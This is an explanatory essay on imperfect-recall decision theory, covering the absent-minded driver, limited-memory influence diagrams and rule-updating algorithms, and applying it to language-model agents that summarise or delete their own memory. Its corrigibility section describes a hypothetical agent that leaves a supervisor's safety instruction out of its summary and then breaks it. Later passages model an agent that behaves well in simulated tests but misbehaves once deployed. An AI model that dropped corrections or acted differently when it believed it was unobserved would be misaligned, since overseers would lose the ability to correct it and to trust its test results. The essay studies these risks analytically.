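# Imperfect-recall decision theory and agents that choose what to forget

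## How decision theory represents memory, forgetting and correction

In decision theory and game theory, an agent has imperfect recall if it ever acts without information it once had, or without knowing what it did earlier. Most classical theory assumes this never happens. The assumption fails for an organisation that loses its files, and for a software agent that condenses or deletes the records it relies on.

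In a simple example, an agent looks after a pump. In the morning it learns from an inspection report whether the pump is sound, has a worn bearing or has a cracked shaft, which are equally likely. It writes "fine" or "fault" on a slip of paper and then loses the report. In the evening it has only the slip, and it must leave the pump alone, replace the bearing or replace the shaft. The right response has utility 1 and a wrong one has utility 0.

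A strategy is a complete rule for acting. Here it assigns a word to each possible report and a response to each word, which makes 72 strategies (eight ways of writing times nine ways of responding). An information set is a group of situations that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts, so it must follow the same rule in all of them. All evenings with "fault" on the slip form one information set, so the agent must make the same repair whatever the state of the pump.

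The planning-stage optimum, also called the ex ante optimum, is the strategy with the highest expected payoff as judged before anything has happened. One such strategy is to write "fine" for a sound pump and "fault" for either defect, then to leave the pump alone on "fine" and replace the bearing on "fault". It succeeds two times in three. No strategy does better, because with two words the agent can choose between at most two responses, and the pump has three possible conditions. The choice of words is arbitrary, so the agent could swap them without loss if it also swapped its evening responses. The agent's memory code is the rule that links what it observed to what it stored, and a reader who does not know the code cannot interpret the slip.

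### Perfect recall and two ways of losing it

Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953. As quoted in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025), he defined perfect recall as roughly the condition that the rules let each player remember everything she knew at her earlier moves and every choice she made there. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) turns this into a test. It defines an agent's experience in a situation as the list of information sets the agent has passed through and the actions it took on the way. Recall is perfect if any two situations in the same information set come with the same experience. The pump agent fails this test because, on an evening with "fault" on the slip, its experience may include reading about a bearing or reading about a shaft,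 and it can no longer tell which.

An agent that never saw the report would know just as little in the evening, but it could still have perfect recall because it would have forgotten nothing. This kind of ignorance is called imperfect information. It is common in game theory and causes none of the problems described here.

The pump agent forgets a fact, but an agent can also forget its own move. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) describes a coin-matching game in which a player, Bob, submits his choice in advance and must confirm it on the day. He does not remember his first choice, and he forfeits if the two differ.

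An absent-minded agent cannot tell whether it has already faced the present decision. Suppose that the pump needs oil exactly once a day, the agent passes it twice, and the only word on the slip is "oil". The agent finds the same slip and the same pump each time, so it does not know whether this is its first visit or its second. Both visits belong to the same information set, even though the first leads to the second. The standard example is a driver who cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second.

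Randomising can help an absent-minded agent. The oiling agent adds oil twice if its rule is "add oil" and lets the pump run dry if its rule is "don't". If it tosses a coin on each visit, it adds exactly one dose half the time. Tossing one coin at dawn to decide both visits does not help, because the agent then does the same thing each time. Game theorists call the separate tosses a behavioural strategy and the single toss at the start a mixed strategy. Kuhn's theorem, as Foo and Schipper state it, is that a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability. A result that Piccione and Rubinstein take from earlier work by John Isbell matters more for an agent deciding alone. If such an agent is not absent-minded, it always has a strategy that does not randomise and is at least as good as any that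 does.

A plan is time-inconsistent if it was best when the agent made it but the agent no longer judges it best when the time comes to carry it out. The usual causes are a change of taste or new information about the world. Imperfect recall can also cause it when tastes stay the same, as the pump example shows. Suppose the report reveals either a worn bearing or a cracked shaft, with equal chances, and the agent no longer has the slip. In the morning the agent can call a mechanic, for a payoff of 2 in either case. It can also wait until evening, when it will no longer know which part is at fault. The right repair then has a payoff of 3 for the bearing and 4 for the shaft, and the wrong one has a payoff of 0. The best plan in advance is to call the mechanic if the bearing is worn, to wait if the shaft is cracked, and to replace the shaft in the evening, which gives an expected payoff of 3.

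Now the agent reads that the bearing is worn. Waiting and replacing the bearing would yield 3, and the plan yields only 2, so the agent would like to switch. But in the evening it won't know about the switch and will replace the shaft. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem with the same structure, and they seem right that the description is incomplete until it specifies how far the agent can use what it knows now to influence what it does later. The difficulty goes away if the agent can leave itself a message. Otherwise the original plan stands, because the agent can't carry out the switch it wants.

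Researchers disagree about whether such a conflict is a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry distinguish the planning stage from the action stage and argue that an agent should weigh different things at each, without inconsistency.

### The same agent as a diagram

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Circles stand for chance nodes, which the agent does not choose, squares for decisions, and diamonds for utility, the payoffs. An arrow into a square is an information arrow, which means that the agent knows what is at the arrow's tail when it decides. An arrow into a circle means that the probabilities there depend on what is at the tail. The diagram for the pump with its slip has a circle for the pump's condition, a square for the word, a second square for the evening's response and a diamond for the payoff. Information arrows run from the condition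 to the word and from the word to the response. Arrows also run from the condition and the response to the diamond, because the payoff depends on both. The absence of an arrow from the condition to the response represents the lost report.

Traditional influence diagrams assume no forgetting, meaning that whoever makes a decision knows all earlier observations and decisions. In 2001, Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped this assumption in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* and called the result a limited-memory influence diagram, or LIMID. In a LIMID, the decision maker knows only the variables with arrows leading into the current decision. Their example is a pig breeder who each month gets the result of a fallible disease test for a pig and decides whether to pay for an injection. With full records, the breeder's third decision can depend on three test results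 and two earlier treatment decisions, which have 32 possible combinations. A breeder who keeps no records knows only the latest result, so the rule has to cover just two cases, positive and negative.

A modeler can also remove only some of the arrows. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Khaled, Hansen and Yuan, 2013) models a robot in a maze that remembers all its past moves but none of its past sensor readings. The robot senses the walls around it, but several cells have the same walls, so the forgotten readings might have helped it work out where it was.

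The pump diagram also shows why memory problems are awkward to solve. Write $w(c)$ for the word the agent stores when the condition is $c$, and $r(m)$ for its response to the word $m$. The expected payoff is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,u(c,\,r(w(c))).$$

The best writing rule $w$ depends on how the evening self will read the slip, and the best reading rule $r$ depends on how the morning self wrote it. Neither can come first. A LIMID is soluble, or has sufficient recall, when the agent can optimise its decisions one at a time in a suitable order, without knowing the rules used by earlier decisions. The pump with its slip is not soluble. Put back the missing arrow and it becomes so, since an agent that knows the condition has no need to ask how it wrote the slip. (Methods for solving LIMIDs of both sorts exist; the hard ones are costly.)

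Fox and colleagues point out that an ordinary diagram looks the same whether Bob is forgetful, and has forgotten what he chose, or absent-minded, and has forgotten whether he chose. To separate the cases, they add a node for each decision rule. Forgetful Bob has two rules, one for each decision, while absent-minded Bob has one rule that he uses for both.

### Where a language-model agent keeps its memory

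A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model repeatedly. At each step, the model reads some text and produces the next step, which may be a reply or a command to a tool such as a file editor. The model's weights store what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while it works. Information specific to the job is held in the working context, the text the model reads at each step, which includes its instructions and its own earlier steps. The context has a maximum length. When a long job fills it, either the model or the software around it replaces the record with a shorter summary, a process called compaction. Many agents can also save notes to files or a database and read them back days later. A fact from the job that is in neither the context nor a saved note is lost for that job.

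In the pump example, the old context corresponds to the report, and the summary or note corresponds to the slip. In simple systems, the agent doesn't choose what to forget, because the software cuts off the oldest text. In others, the model writes the summary itself and has commands for saving, editing and deleting notes, and developers now train models to use them well. Each such step is a write decision, which is a decision about what to store, change or delete in memory for later use. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) also mention splitting a task among several instances of a model, each of which holds its own private information and discards it afterwards.

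Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledged that people can affect what they remember, but they did not allow their decision maker to use any external device to keep track of information. Language-model agents, however, rely mostly on external devices for memory.

### Corrections and corrigibility

Human instructions also reach such an agent as text, and some of them are corrections: instructions to stop, change course or adopt a different goal. Corrigibility is the disposition to accept corrections and not to prevent, evade or undo them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the usual reference, lists at least four requirements. The agent must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, or at least report that they are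 broken. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

They did not expect any of this by default. An agent that maximises a measure of value U will rate a future in which it maximises something else as worse according to U, even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it the other goal. They also thought little of adding penalties for deception, arguing that a penalty only leads the agent to look for tricks that the definition of deception does not cover.

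Later writers often define corrigibility with fewer demands. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, counts a goal as corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels, and gives a method for constructing a corrigible version of nearly any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four demands but sets aside repair and preservation because they go beyond the question of whether an agent lets itself be shut down.

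Preservation is the demand that matters most for an agent that edits its own memory. Suppose a supervisor tells the agent at nine o'clock never to run the pump without its guard. The agent complies all morning. At noon it compacts its context and leaves the instruction out, and at three it runs the pump unguarded. The correction has stopped working, but a test of immediate obedience would not detect the failure, because the agent never defied an instruction it could see. Soares and colleagues wrote about subsystems and self-modification, not notes or summaries, so applying their fourth demand to a deleted instruction is a small inference.

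### Forgetting as a limit, an imposition or a choice

The instruction might be missing from the noon summary because there was no room for it, or because the agent had a reason to drop it. Decision theorists have mostly studied the first kind of case, where the agent forgets because it can only store or pass on so much. A team whose members cannot communicate can be modelled the same way, as a single player who forgets.

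Other people may also make an agent forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical AI that screens possible blood donors and must delete what it learned about those it turned down, because few people would confide in it otherwise. Another example is safety testing in simulated environments. An agent that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test, as the software in some Volkswagen diesel cars did during emissions checks. Testers therefore need the agent to forget whether it has been in a simulation before.

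We can ask whether a rational agent would ever want to forget only if forgetting is a choice. Schlegel and Sun model this choice by giving a player one extra action, which they picture as taking a pill, that merges some of the player's later information sets. Taking the pill does not itself change payoffs. The player remembers taking it, and the other players see this happen.

On the face of it, nobody should take the pill. If the pump agent gets a third word for its slip without giving anything up, it can still use any two-word strategy by leaving the new word unused. Its best expected payoff therefore cannot fall, and in this case it rises from 2/3 to 1. The same argument applies to any addition to memory that requires no sacrifice, provided that the agent's goal stays fixed, nobody else reacts to what it remembers, and the agent optimises its writing and reading together. Without joint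 optimisation, the agent can get stuck with a lower payoff. If the morning self always writes "fine" and the evening self always leaves the pump alone, the agent succeeds one time in three, and neither self can improve on that by changing only its own rule, even with a longer slip.

The second condition may not hold for Schlegel and Sun's pill, because the other players see the agent take it and may treat the agent differently as a result. For example, a seller may be willing to show a secret to a buyer who is certain to forget it unless he pays. This is commitment by forgetting, which means giving up information so that one's later self cannot act on it.

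## The absent-minded driver and the gap between planning and acting

In the standard example of absent-mindedness, from Piccione and Rubinstein, a driver sits in a bar late at night and plans her trip home. To get home she must take the second exit of a motorway, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area and has a payoff of 0. If she passes both, she cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the road, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and when she reaches one she cannot remember whether she has already passed another. She knows all this while she is still in the bar.

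If she does not randomise, she has only two plans. Exiting whenever she can means leaving at the first exit and getting 0, while always continuing gets her 1. So she plans to continue, and accepts that she won't get home.

Then she reaches an exit. She learns nothing new, because she knew she would reach one, and her preferences have not changed since she was in the bar. But a driver who always continues passes two exits on every trip, so she assigns probability one half to being at each. Exiting now seems to be worth 2, the average of 0 and 4, while the motel is worth only 1. If she acts on this reasoning, she will do so at the first exit and get 0. She may notice this, reason that a driver who always exits must be at the first exit, where it is better to continue, and so return to her plan of continuing.

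Piccione and Rubinstein saw a conflict between the principle that the driver should keep an optimal plan unless her information or tastes change and the principle that she should maximise her expected payoff at every moment, given her beliefs.

### The sums in the bar and on the road

Randomising softens the conflict but does not remove it. Suppose the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit and makes a separate draw each time. She ends up at the motel with probability $p^2$ and at home with probability $p(1-p)$, so the trip is worth

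$$V(p)=p^2+4p(1-p)=4p-3p^2.$$

Tossing a fair coin at each exit yields 1.25, which already beats the motel. The best choice is $p=2/3$, which yields 4/3.

On the road, she has to ask which exit she is at. With $p=2/3$, three trips take her past the first exit three times and past the second exit twice on average, so she gives the first exit a probability of 0.6. Write $\alpha$ for this probability. From the first exit, a rule $p$ is worth $V(p)$. From the second it is worth $4(1-p)+p$, or $4-3p$. A driver who reviews her rule at an exit therefore maximises

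$$\alpha\,(4p-3p^2)+(1-\alpha)(4-3p).$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ this is highest at $p=1/3$, so switching to that rule seems to raise her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who used $p=1/3$ for the whole trip would average only 1, less than the 4/3 she expected from her plan in the bar.

She would not stick with the new rule either. Under it she reaches the second exit less often, so $\alpha$ rises to 3/4 and on a fresh review she would choose $p=1/2$. In general, if her current rule is to continue with probability $q$, then $\alpha=1/(1+q)$ and on review she would choose $p=2/3-q/2$. This matches her current rule only at $q=4/9$, which means exiting with probability 5/9. This is the only time-consistent rule, but from the bar it is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than her original, time-inconsistent plan is worth.

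The trouble is that the reviewer's sum double-counts trips that reach the second exit. Multiplying the sum by $1+q$ gives $V(p)+q(4-3p)$. The first term is the value of the whole trip, including what happens at the second exit, and the second term adds that part again. The driver therefore tilts her rule towards what would be good at the second exit.

### What the driver controls at an exit

A journal symposium on the example followed in 1997. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) sorted the replies by whether the driver plans before setting out and how much of her later behaviour she can control.

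Aumann and colleagues hold that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. She must take her behaviour at the other exit as given, and she knows that she will reason the same way at both. Suppose she expects to use $p=2/3$ at the other exit. Exiting now is worth $0.4\times4$, or 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, and the weighted average is also 1.6, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described this approach, which they called "modified multiselves", and had proved that an optimal plan always passes its test.

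Itzhak Gilboa reached the same answer by replacing the driver with two agents who share her payoffs. Each is equally likely to come to an exit first, and each takes the other's behaviour as fixed. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the one where both follow the 2/3 rule. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which no single absent-minded driver can achieve, so Piccione and Rubinstein doubted that the two-agent game is the same problem.

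Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, takes a less strict view, letting an agent change its present action and its plans for situations that the original plan would never reach. In all other situations, the agent expects to do what it planned, because its later self will see no sign of a change and will assume there was none. Every optimal plan also passes this test, but so do some inferior plans. In the driver's case, the test covers only her present action, because her plan reaches both exits.

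Joseph Halpern allowed the driver to revise her whole rule but assumed that any review happens at the first exit. Then $\alpha=1$, and the review repeats the calculation she made at the bar. One possible justification is that a driver who wants to change her plan would have changed it at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that a driver who learns something from wanting to change should also learn something from not wanting to. If she confirms her plan, she could still be at the second exit.

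The 5/9 rule also has defenders. Barton Lipman described a driver who assumes that whatever rule she picks now will govern this exit and any later one. Aumann and colleagues thought that controlling a future exit this way would take wizardry. They have a point, because a revised rule that persisted would itself be a memory. If the driver found it at an exit, she would know that she had already passed one.

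Piccione and Rubinstein answered that the rival assumption is just as mysterious, because it is unclear why a driver who departs from her plan should treat this as a single event, with no bearing on what she will do when the same circumstances recur. They imagined a program that computes the rational rule and runs at each exit. After it gives its answer, the driver can type Y to carry it out, or N to erase the program and install another that continues with some stated probability from then on. If the answer is 2/3 and she assumes that she typed Y at any earlier exit, typing N gives her a higher expected payoff for every stated probability between 0 and 2/3. All of these replacements are worse when judged from the bar. The 5/9 rule is the only one she would never expect to gain by replacing.

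This reply is fair but limited, and it also exposes a weakness in the 5/9 rule. If the driver's later choices match her present one because she reasons the same way each time, then any earlier choice matched it too. Yet the review lets her change her choice at a future exit along with her present one, while holding fixed the probability that she has already passed an exit. It is hard to think of a driver whose present choice would be tied to her later choices but not to her earlier ones.

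Updateless decision theory, a later proposal, drops the review. It treats the trip as a program that calls the driver's rule up to twice, with a separate random draw each time, and picks the rule with the best average result. This is the same calculation as at the bar, and it yields 2/3. It never uses the probability of being at the first exit, which makes it simple but leaves open what the driver should believe. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also separates what she should believe from what she should do. It accepts that her evaluation of her strategy changes on the road, but argues that the danger of her reneging on it is only apparent.

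Piccione and Rubinstein said that they had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they called commitment to the best advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Most of these writers therefore largely agree on how the driver should act.

### Two ways to count

The figure of 0.6 came from counting visits. Over many trips, 60% of the driver's visits to an exit are to the first one. Piccione and Rubinstein used this rule but also found another reasonable, which divides the probability of each trip equally among the visits it contains. If a driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, half her trips end at the first exit and the other half include one visit to each. When she is at an exit, the probability that it is the first one is 2/3 under the first rule and 3/4 under the second. Philosophers argue over the same choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes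 once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking.

A traveller who assigns probabilities by counting trips can lose money. Suppose a coin flip sends her down a left-hand road with one stop or a right-hand road with two, and she can't tell the three stops apart. If she counts trips, she gives the left-hand stop a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. At every stop, someone offers her a bet that pays $1.10 if she is on the left-hand road and costs her $1 if she is on the right. She expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But she wins once on the left-hand road and loses twice on the right, so she loses an average of 45 cents per trip. If she counted visits instead, she would give each stop a probability of 1/3 and decline the bet.

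The money pump also depends on her judging each bet as if it were the only one. If she recognises that accepting now means accepting at every stop, she can count trips and still see that the policy loses 45 cents.

Adam Grove and Halpern pointed out in the symposium that counting visits has an odd consequence. With the 2/3 rule, the driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when she reaches an exit, even though she was certain to reach one. At the exit, she would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, though she would have thought it fair in the bar.

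Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), makes this kind of shift look less strange. At each exit, a passenger can buy a $30 lottery ticket that pays $100 if the car ends up at the motel. The driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, so the chance of ending up at the motel is 1/4 at the first exit and 1/2 at the second. A ticket bought at the first exit loses $5 on average, and one bought at the second gains $20. A passenger who can't tell the exits apart and buys a ticket at each one she reaches gains an average of $5 per trip, even though she would be right to refuse a single ticket at the start.

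Counting visits and counting trips can both support the plan the driver made in the bar, if she pairs each with a suitable view of what she controls. If she counts visits, she should hold her behaviour at the other exit fixed. If she counts trips, she should regard herself as choosing a rule for every visit, including any that has already happened, so the value of a rule is again $V(p)$. Other pairings lead her away from the 2/3 plan. If she counts trips while holding the other exit fixed, she values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, so she continues for certain. The 5/9 rule comes from counting visits while assuming she controls later exits.

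### Stable plans that are not the best plans

The approach that holds everything else fixed extends to games with several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, proved that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which no player gains by changing a single present action. An ordinary equilibrium in strategies that randomise separately at each decision may not exist. In their example, a policeman chases the absent-minded driver and waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, while a camera guards the second exit. The driver gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. Whatever the policeman does, she does better by always exiting or always continuing than by mixing the two. But if the policeman can predict which she will do, he catches her, and she would then gain by switching.

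The single-action equilibrium fills this gap but leaves the driver with a bad rule. She continues with probability 0.62, the policeman waits at the first exit with probability 0.45, and she escapes 38% of the time. Her rule is the worst she could use against this policeman; always taking the first exit would let her escape 55% of the time. She gains nothing by changing her action at a single visit, and from there she cannot see that changing it at every visit would help her.

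Calculus explains how this can happen. If the original driver continues with probability $c$ and exits with probability $e$, her payoff is the polynomial $c^2+4ce$. Its partial derivative is $2c+4e$ for continuing and $4c$ for exiting. Both equal 8/3 at the planning optimum, so shifting a little probability from one action to the other doesn't change her payoff to a first approximation. Tewolde and colleagues explain that each derivative is a sum over all the points where the agent might be, in which each term is the chance of reaching that point times the payoff from taking the action there just once. They call a strategy a CDT equilibrium if it uses only actions for which this sum is highest. The name comes from causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. These equilibria are exactly the first-order optima of the payoff polynomial. Such a point may be the global maximum,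 a lower local maximum or, as with the policeman, a minimum.

Testing AI systems in simulation creates problems of this form. Suppose an agent cannot tell a test from real use. The testers run a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. Otherwise they deploy it. The agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use, 1 for behaving well there, and 0 if it fails a test. Always misbehaving has an expected payoff of 2, because the agent is deployed without testing one time in five. Behaving well with a probability of about 0.55 raises the expected payoff to 2.43. But always misbehaving is also a CDT equilibrium, because an agent that behaved well just once would probably fail the next test or, if it was already in real use, get 1 instead of 10. Two agents with the same goal could therefore behave very differently, and neither would find a reason to change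 by reconsidering one action at a time.

Finding the best overall strategy can be very hard, because any problem of maximising a polynomial whose variables lie between 0 and 1 can be written as an imperfect-recall problem. Chance picks one term of the polynomial, each variable becomes an information set, and each appearance of the variable becomes a visit to that set. For example, an agent might have to satisfy a list of logical clauses, such as "A or not B or C". Chance picks a clause, and the agent must say whether each variable in it is true, one at a time, without remembering the clause or its earlier answers. Its strategy amounts to a single assignment of truth values, and it can be sure of success only if one assignment satisfies every clause. Finding out whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so a method that solved it quickly in all cases would also solve many other problems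 thought to be intractable. Accepting an approximate answer does not help, because it is still NP-complete to tell whether some strategy reaches a target payoff or every strategy misses it by a fixed margin below 1/8.

These are worst cases, so Tewolde and colleagues tested how methods perform on 61 generated problems, with decision trees of up to 23 million points. Some problems involve simulated testing, some have an agent search a network for suitable candidates and forget the unsuitable ones already tried, and the rest are random. The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best overall strategy if it finishes, with methods that look only for first-order optima. Gradient descent takes small steps toward a higher expected payoff, and AMSGrad adapts the size of its steps. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would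 have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best payoff found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
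| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi usually had four hours per problem but finished only small ones, which had at most about 100,000 points for simulated testing and 20,000 for the rest. Regret matching was often much faster than gradient descent and tended to find better strategies. AMSGrad converged most often, but Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it on each problem and kept the best, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

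On the simulated-testing problems that Gurobi solved, the other methods found equally good strategies. They did worse on the random problems. On one with 42,000 points, Gurobi had found a strategy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, and the typical run of every other method ended at 0.65 or below. The results can be far worse in problems designed to produce bad results. In one family of examples, the decision recurs so often that almost every random starting point leads to a payoff of 0.1 when 8.1 is available. The benchmark results are encouraging, but an agent still can't assume that a plan is good just because it has no wish to change it.

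### People in the driver's seat

Absent-mindedness is fairly common in everyday life. Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) mention in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* that two of their mothers often cannot remember whether they have taken the day's blood-pressure pill. To see how people behave in such situations, the researchers gave 144 students in Jena the driver's decision problem.

Each student first made plans for 56 road maps, which combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours. For each map, the student decided how many of 100 balls in an imaginary urn to label "continue" and how many to label "exit". A computer drew a ball at each exit and put it back. In the action stage, the students made 144 decisions, each for one exit only, and saw every map twice among many others. Few could remember whether they had seen a given map before. In half the sessions, the choice a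 student made on first seeing a map always applied to the first exit. In the other half, the computer assigned the two choices to the exits at random, so even a student with perfect memory could not have known which exit a choice applied to.

For ten of the payoff sets, the second exit was best, as in the original story. Students continued less often when acting than when planning for all ten sets in all four versions of the experiment, and 37 of these 40 differences were statistically significant at the 10% level. The average probability of continuing when acting was 69.0% of the planned probability if the first sighting governed the first exit, and 85.1% if the computer assigned the exits. One set used the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. For that set, students in one version planned to continue with a probability of 78% but did so with a probability of 44%. In another version, the figures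 were 80% and 76%.

These results match the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's review predicts, and partly match the size. If people planned optimally and then followed the time-consistent rule, they would continue exactly two-thirds as often as planned for every set of payoffs. The 69.0% figure is close to that, but the 85.1% figure, from the sessions with tighter control over memory, is not.

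Other findings suggest a simpler cause. One payoff set offered 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end, so the best rule was always to exit. Students planned to continue with a probability of 2%, but when acting they continued with a probability of 23%. No version of the driver's reasoning justifies this increase, which makes sense only for someone who imagines being at the second exit, where continuing yields 30 and exiting yields 10. Some students also had to guess which exit they were at. Those who guessed the second were more likely to exit, even when the computer assigned the exits and the guess was no better than a coin toss.

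Levati and colleagues conclude that people who cannot commit themselves are prone to time inconsistency when they are absent-minded, and the data support that. But the students may have acted on a hunch about where they were rather than on a calculation about both exits. They also all planned first and acted afterwards, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the gap.

### Agents that restart or run as copies

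A program that crashes and resumes from a saved state can be in the driver's position. It reaches an instruction to send a payment and cannot determine whether it sent the payment before the crash. Copies of a program that follow the same instructions without seeing each other's actions face much the same problem.

Such an agent does best to choose a rule for all its runs in advance and follow it. If it reconsiders in the middle of a job, it can ask whether a different action in this run alone would help, with the other runs held fixed. A good rule will pass that test, but a bad one can too, so the search for a better rule has to compare whole rules. The agent should not weight the possible runs by how likely it is to be in each and then choose a new rule as though all later runs would adopt it and no earlier run had. Reasoning this way lowers the driver's expected payoff from 4/3 to 1.

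The agent's probabilities about which run it is in still matter for side bets. If each run has its own bet, the agent should count runs, as the passenger should count exits. If there is one bet for the whole job, the agent should use the odds it had at the start.

Randomising also needs care, because if a restart restores the random-number generator, both runs get the same draw. This helps no more than the oiling agent's single coin toss at dawn. The driver's rule of continuing with probability 2/3 then has an expected payoff of only 2/3, and she does best by always continuing, for a payoff of 1.

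A reliable mark made on passing the first exit would help the driver more than any of these refinements. She would continue if she found no mark and exit if she found one, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. But she would have to infer from the mark's absence that she was at the first exit. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* studies drivers whose information does not sort the exits into separate groups. For example, a driver might be able to recognise the second exit but not infer, when she fails to recognise it, that she is at the first. For such drivers, the best advance plan can fail the single-action test, and a driver with more information can do worse than one with less.

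## Limited-memory influence diagrams and plans that depend on forgotten facts

Solving a LIMID means finding the set of decision rules with the highest expected payoff. The usual method changes one rule at a time and holds the rest fixed, similar to the test that a driver can apply at an exit. Lauritzen and Nilsson call this method single policy updating, using "policy" to mean the rule for one decision.

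### Improving one rule at a time

The method can start from any full set of rules. Madsen and Nilsson (2013), in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation*, divide each update into three steps: retract, optimise and replace. The method retracts the rule for one decision and keeps the others. For each possible state of the agent's knowledge at that decision, it then finds the option with the highest expected payoff. It adds the resulting rule to the strategy and moves on to the next decision, stopping when a full round of updates brings no improvement.

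Lauritzen and Nilsson's pig breeder sells each pig in the fourth month, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it is ill. One pig in ten is ill in the first month. In each of the first three months, a test detects illness in 80% of ill pigs and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones. The breeder can then pay 100 kroner for an injection. The injection lowers the chance that an ill pig will still be ill a month later from 90% to 50%, and the chance that a healthy pig will fall ill from 20% to 10%. The breeder keeps no records and knows only the pig's age and its latest test result.

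Suppose the breeder starts with the rule of never injecting, which earns an average of 669.4 kroner per pig. If he updates the third month first, he switches to injecting after a positive test, which raises the average to 723.6. The same change in the second month raises it to 726.8. In the first month he can't improve on doing nothing, because much of the benefit of an early injection fades before the sale. A second round changes nothing, so the method stops. In this case it has found the best strategy available without records. With complete records the breeder could average 729.2, so the records are worth only 2.4 kroner per pig.

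If every update picks a rule that doesn't randomise, the method always stops, because there are finitely many such rules and each round either raises the expected payoff or leaves it unchanged. But the strategy it stops at may not be the best one. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (Liu and Ihler, 2012) gives an example in which two decision makers each choose 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. The payoff is 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and 0 if they differ. If both start at 0, changing either choice alone lowers the payoff from 0.5 to 0, so the method leaves both rules as they are and gets half the best possible payoff. The pump agent got stuck in the same way when it always wrote "fine" and always left the pump alone.

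Lauritzen and Nilsson advise starting with randomised rules, which helps here. Against a coin toss, choosing 1 is worth 0.5 and choosing 0 is worth 0.25, so the first update sets one decision to 1 and the next update sets the other to 1 as well. But a small change to the payoffs makes this starting point unreliable. Suppose choosing 1 first and then 0 has a payoff of −1 instead of 0. Against a coin toss, a first choice of 1 now averages 0, while a first choice of 0 still averages 0.25. If the method updates the first decision before the second, it ends with both at 0. In the opposite order, it ends with both at 1.

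Updating several rules together is safer. Comparing all four pairs of choices would solve this example, but the work grows exponentially with the number of rules in the group.

### When a single pass is enough

The difficulty disappears if the second decision maker can see the first choice. The best rule for the second decision is then to copy the first choice, and given that rule, the best first choice is 1. Updating each decision once is enough, provided the updates run from last to first.

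The general condition for this uses d-separation, a way to tell from a diagram whether one thing could give information about another. Suppose a worn bearing makes the pump overheat, and the heat sets off an alarm. The alarm is evidence about the bearing, but someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing more about the bearing from the alarm, so knowing the temperature blocks the path between them. Knowing a common cause also blocks the path it creates between its effects. If a worn bearing causes both heat and noise, the noise is evidence of heat only to someone who doesn't know the bearing's condition.

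By contrast, a path through a common effect is blocked until we know the effect or something that results from it. For example, a power cut and a seized bearing can each stop the pump but may otherwise be unrelated. If we know that the pump has stopped, finding that the power is on makes a seized bearing more likely. Two nodes are d-separated, given what the agent knows, if this knowledge leaves every path between them blocked.

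*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines solubility by adding a node for each decision rule, with an arrow to the decision it governs. A LIMID is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that, given each decision and what the agent knows when making it, the rules for all earlier decisions are d-separated from the payoffs that decision can affect. The agent therefore does not need to know those earlier rules when making the decision.

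The pump example fails this test. The word on the slip is a common effect of the pump's condition and the writing rule, so reading it in the evening opens a path from the writing rule, through the condition, to the payoff. For example, "fault" may indicate the shaft under one writing rule and the bearing under another. Reversing the order of the decisions doesn't help, because the payoff from writing a word depends on what the evening self will do with it. Knowing the pump's condition in the evening would block the path.

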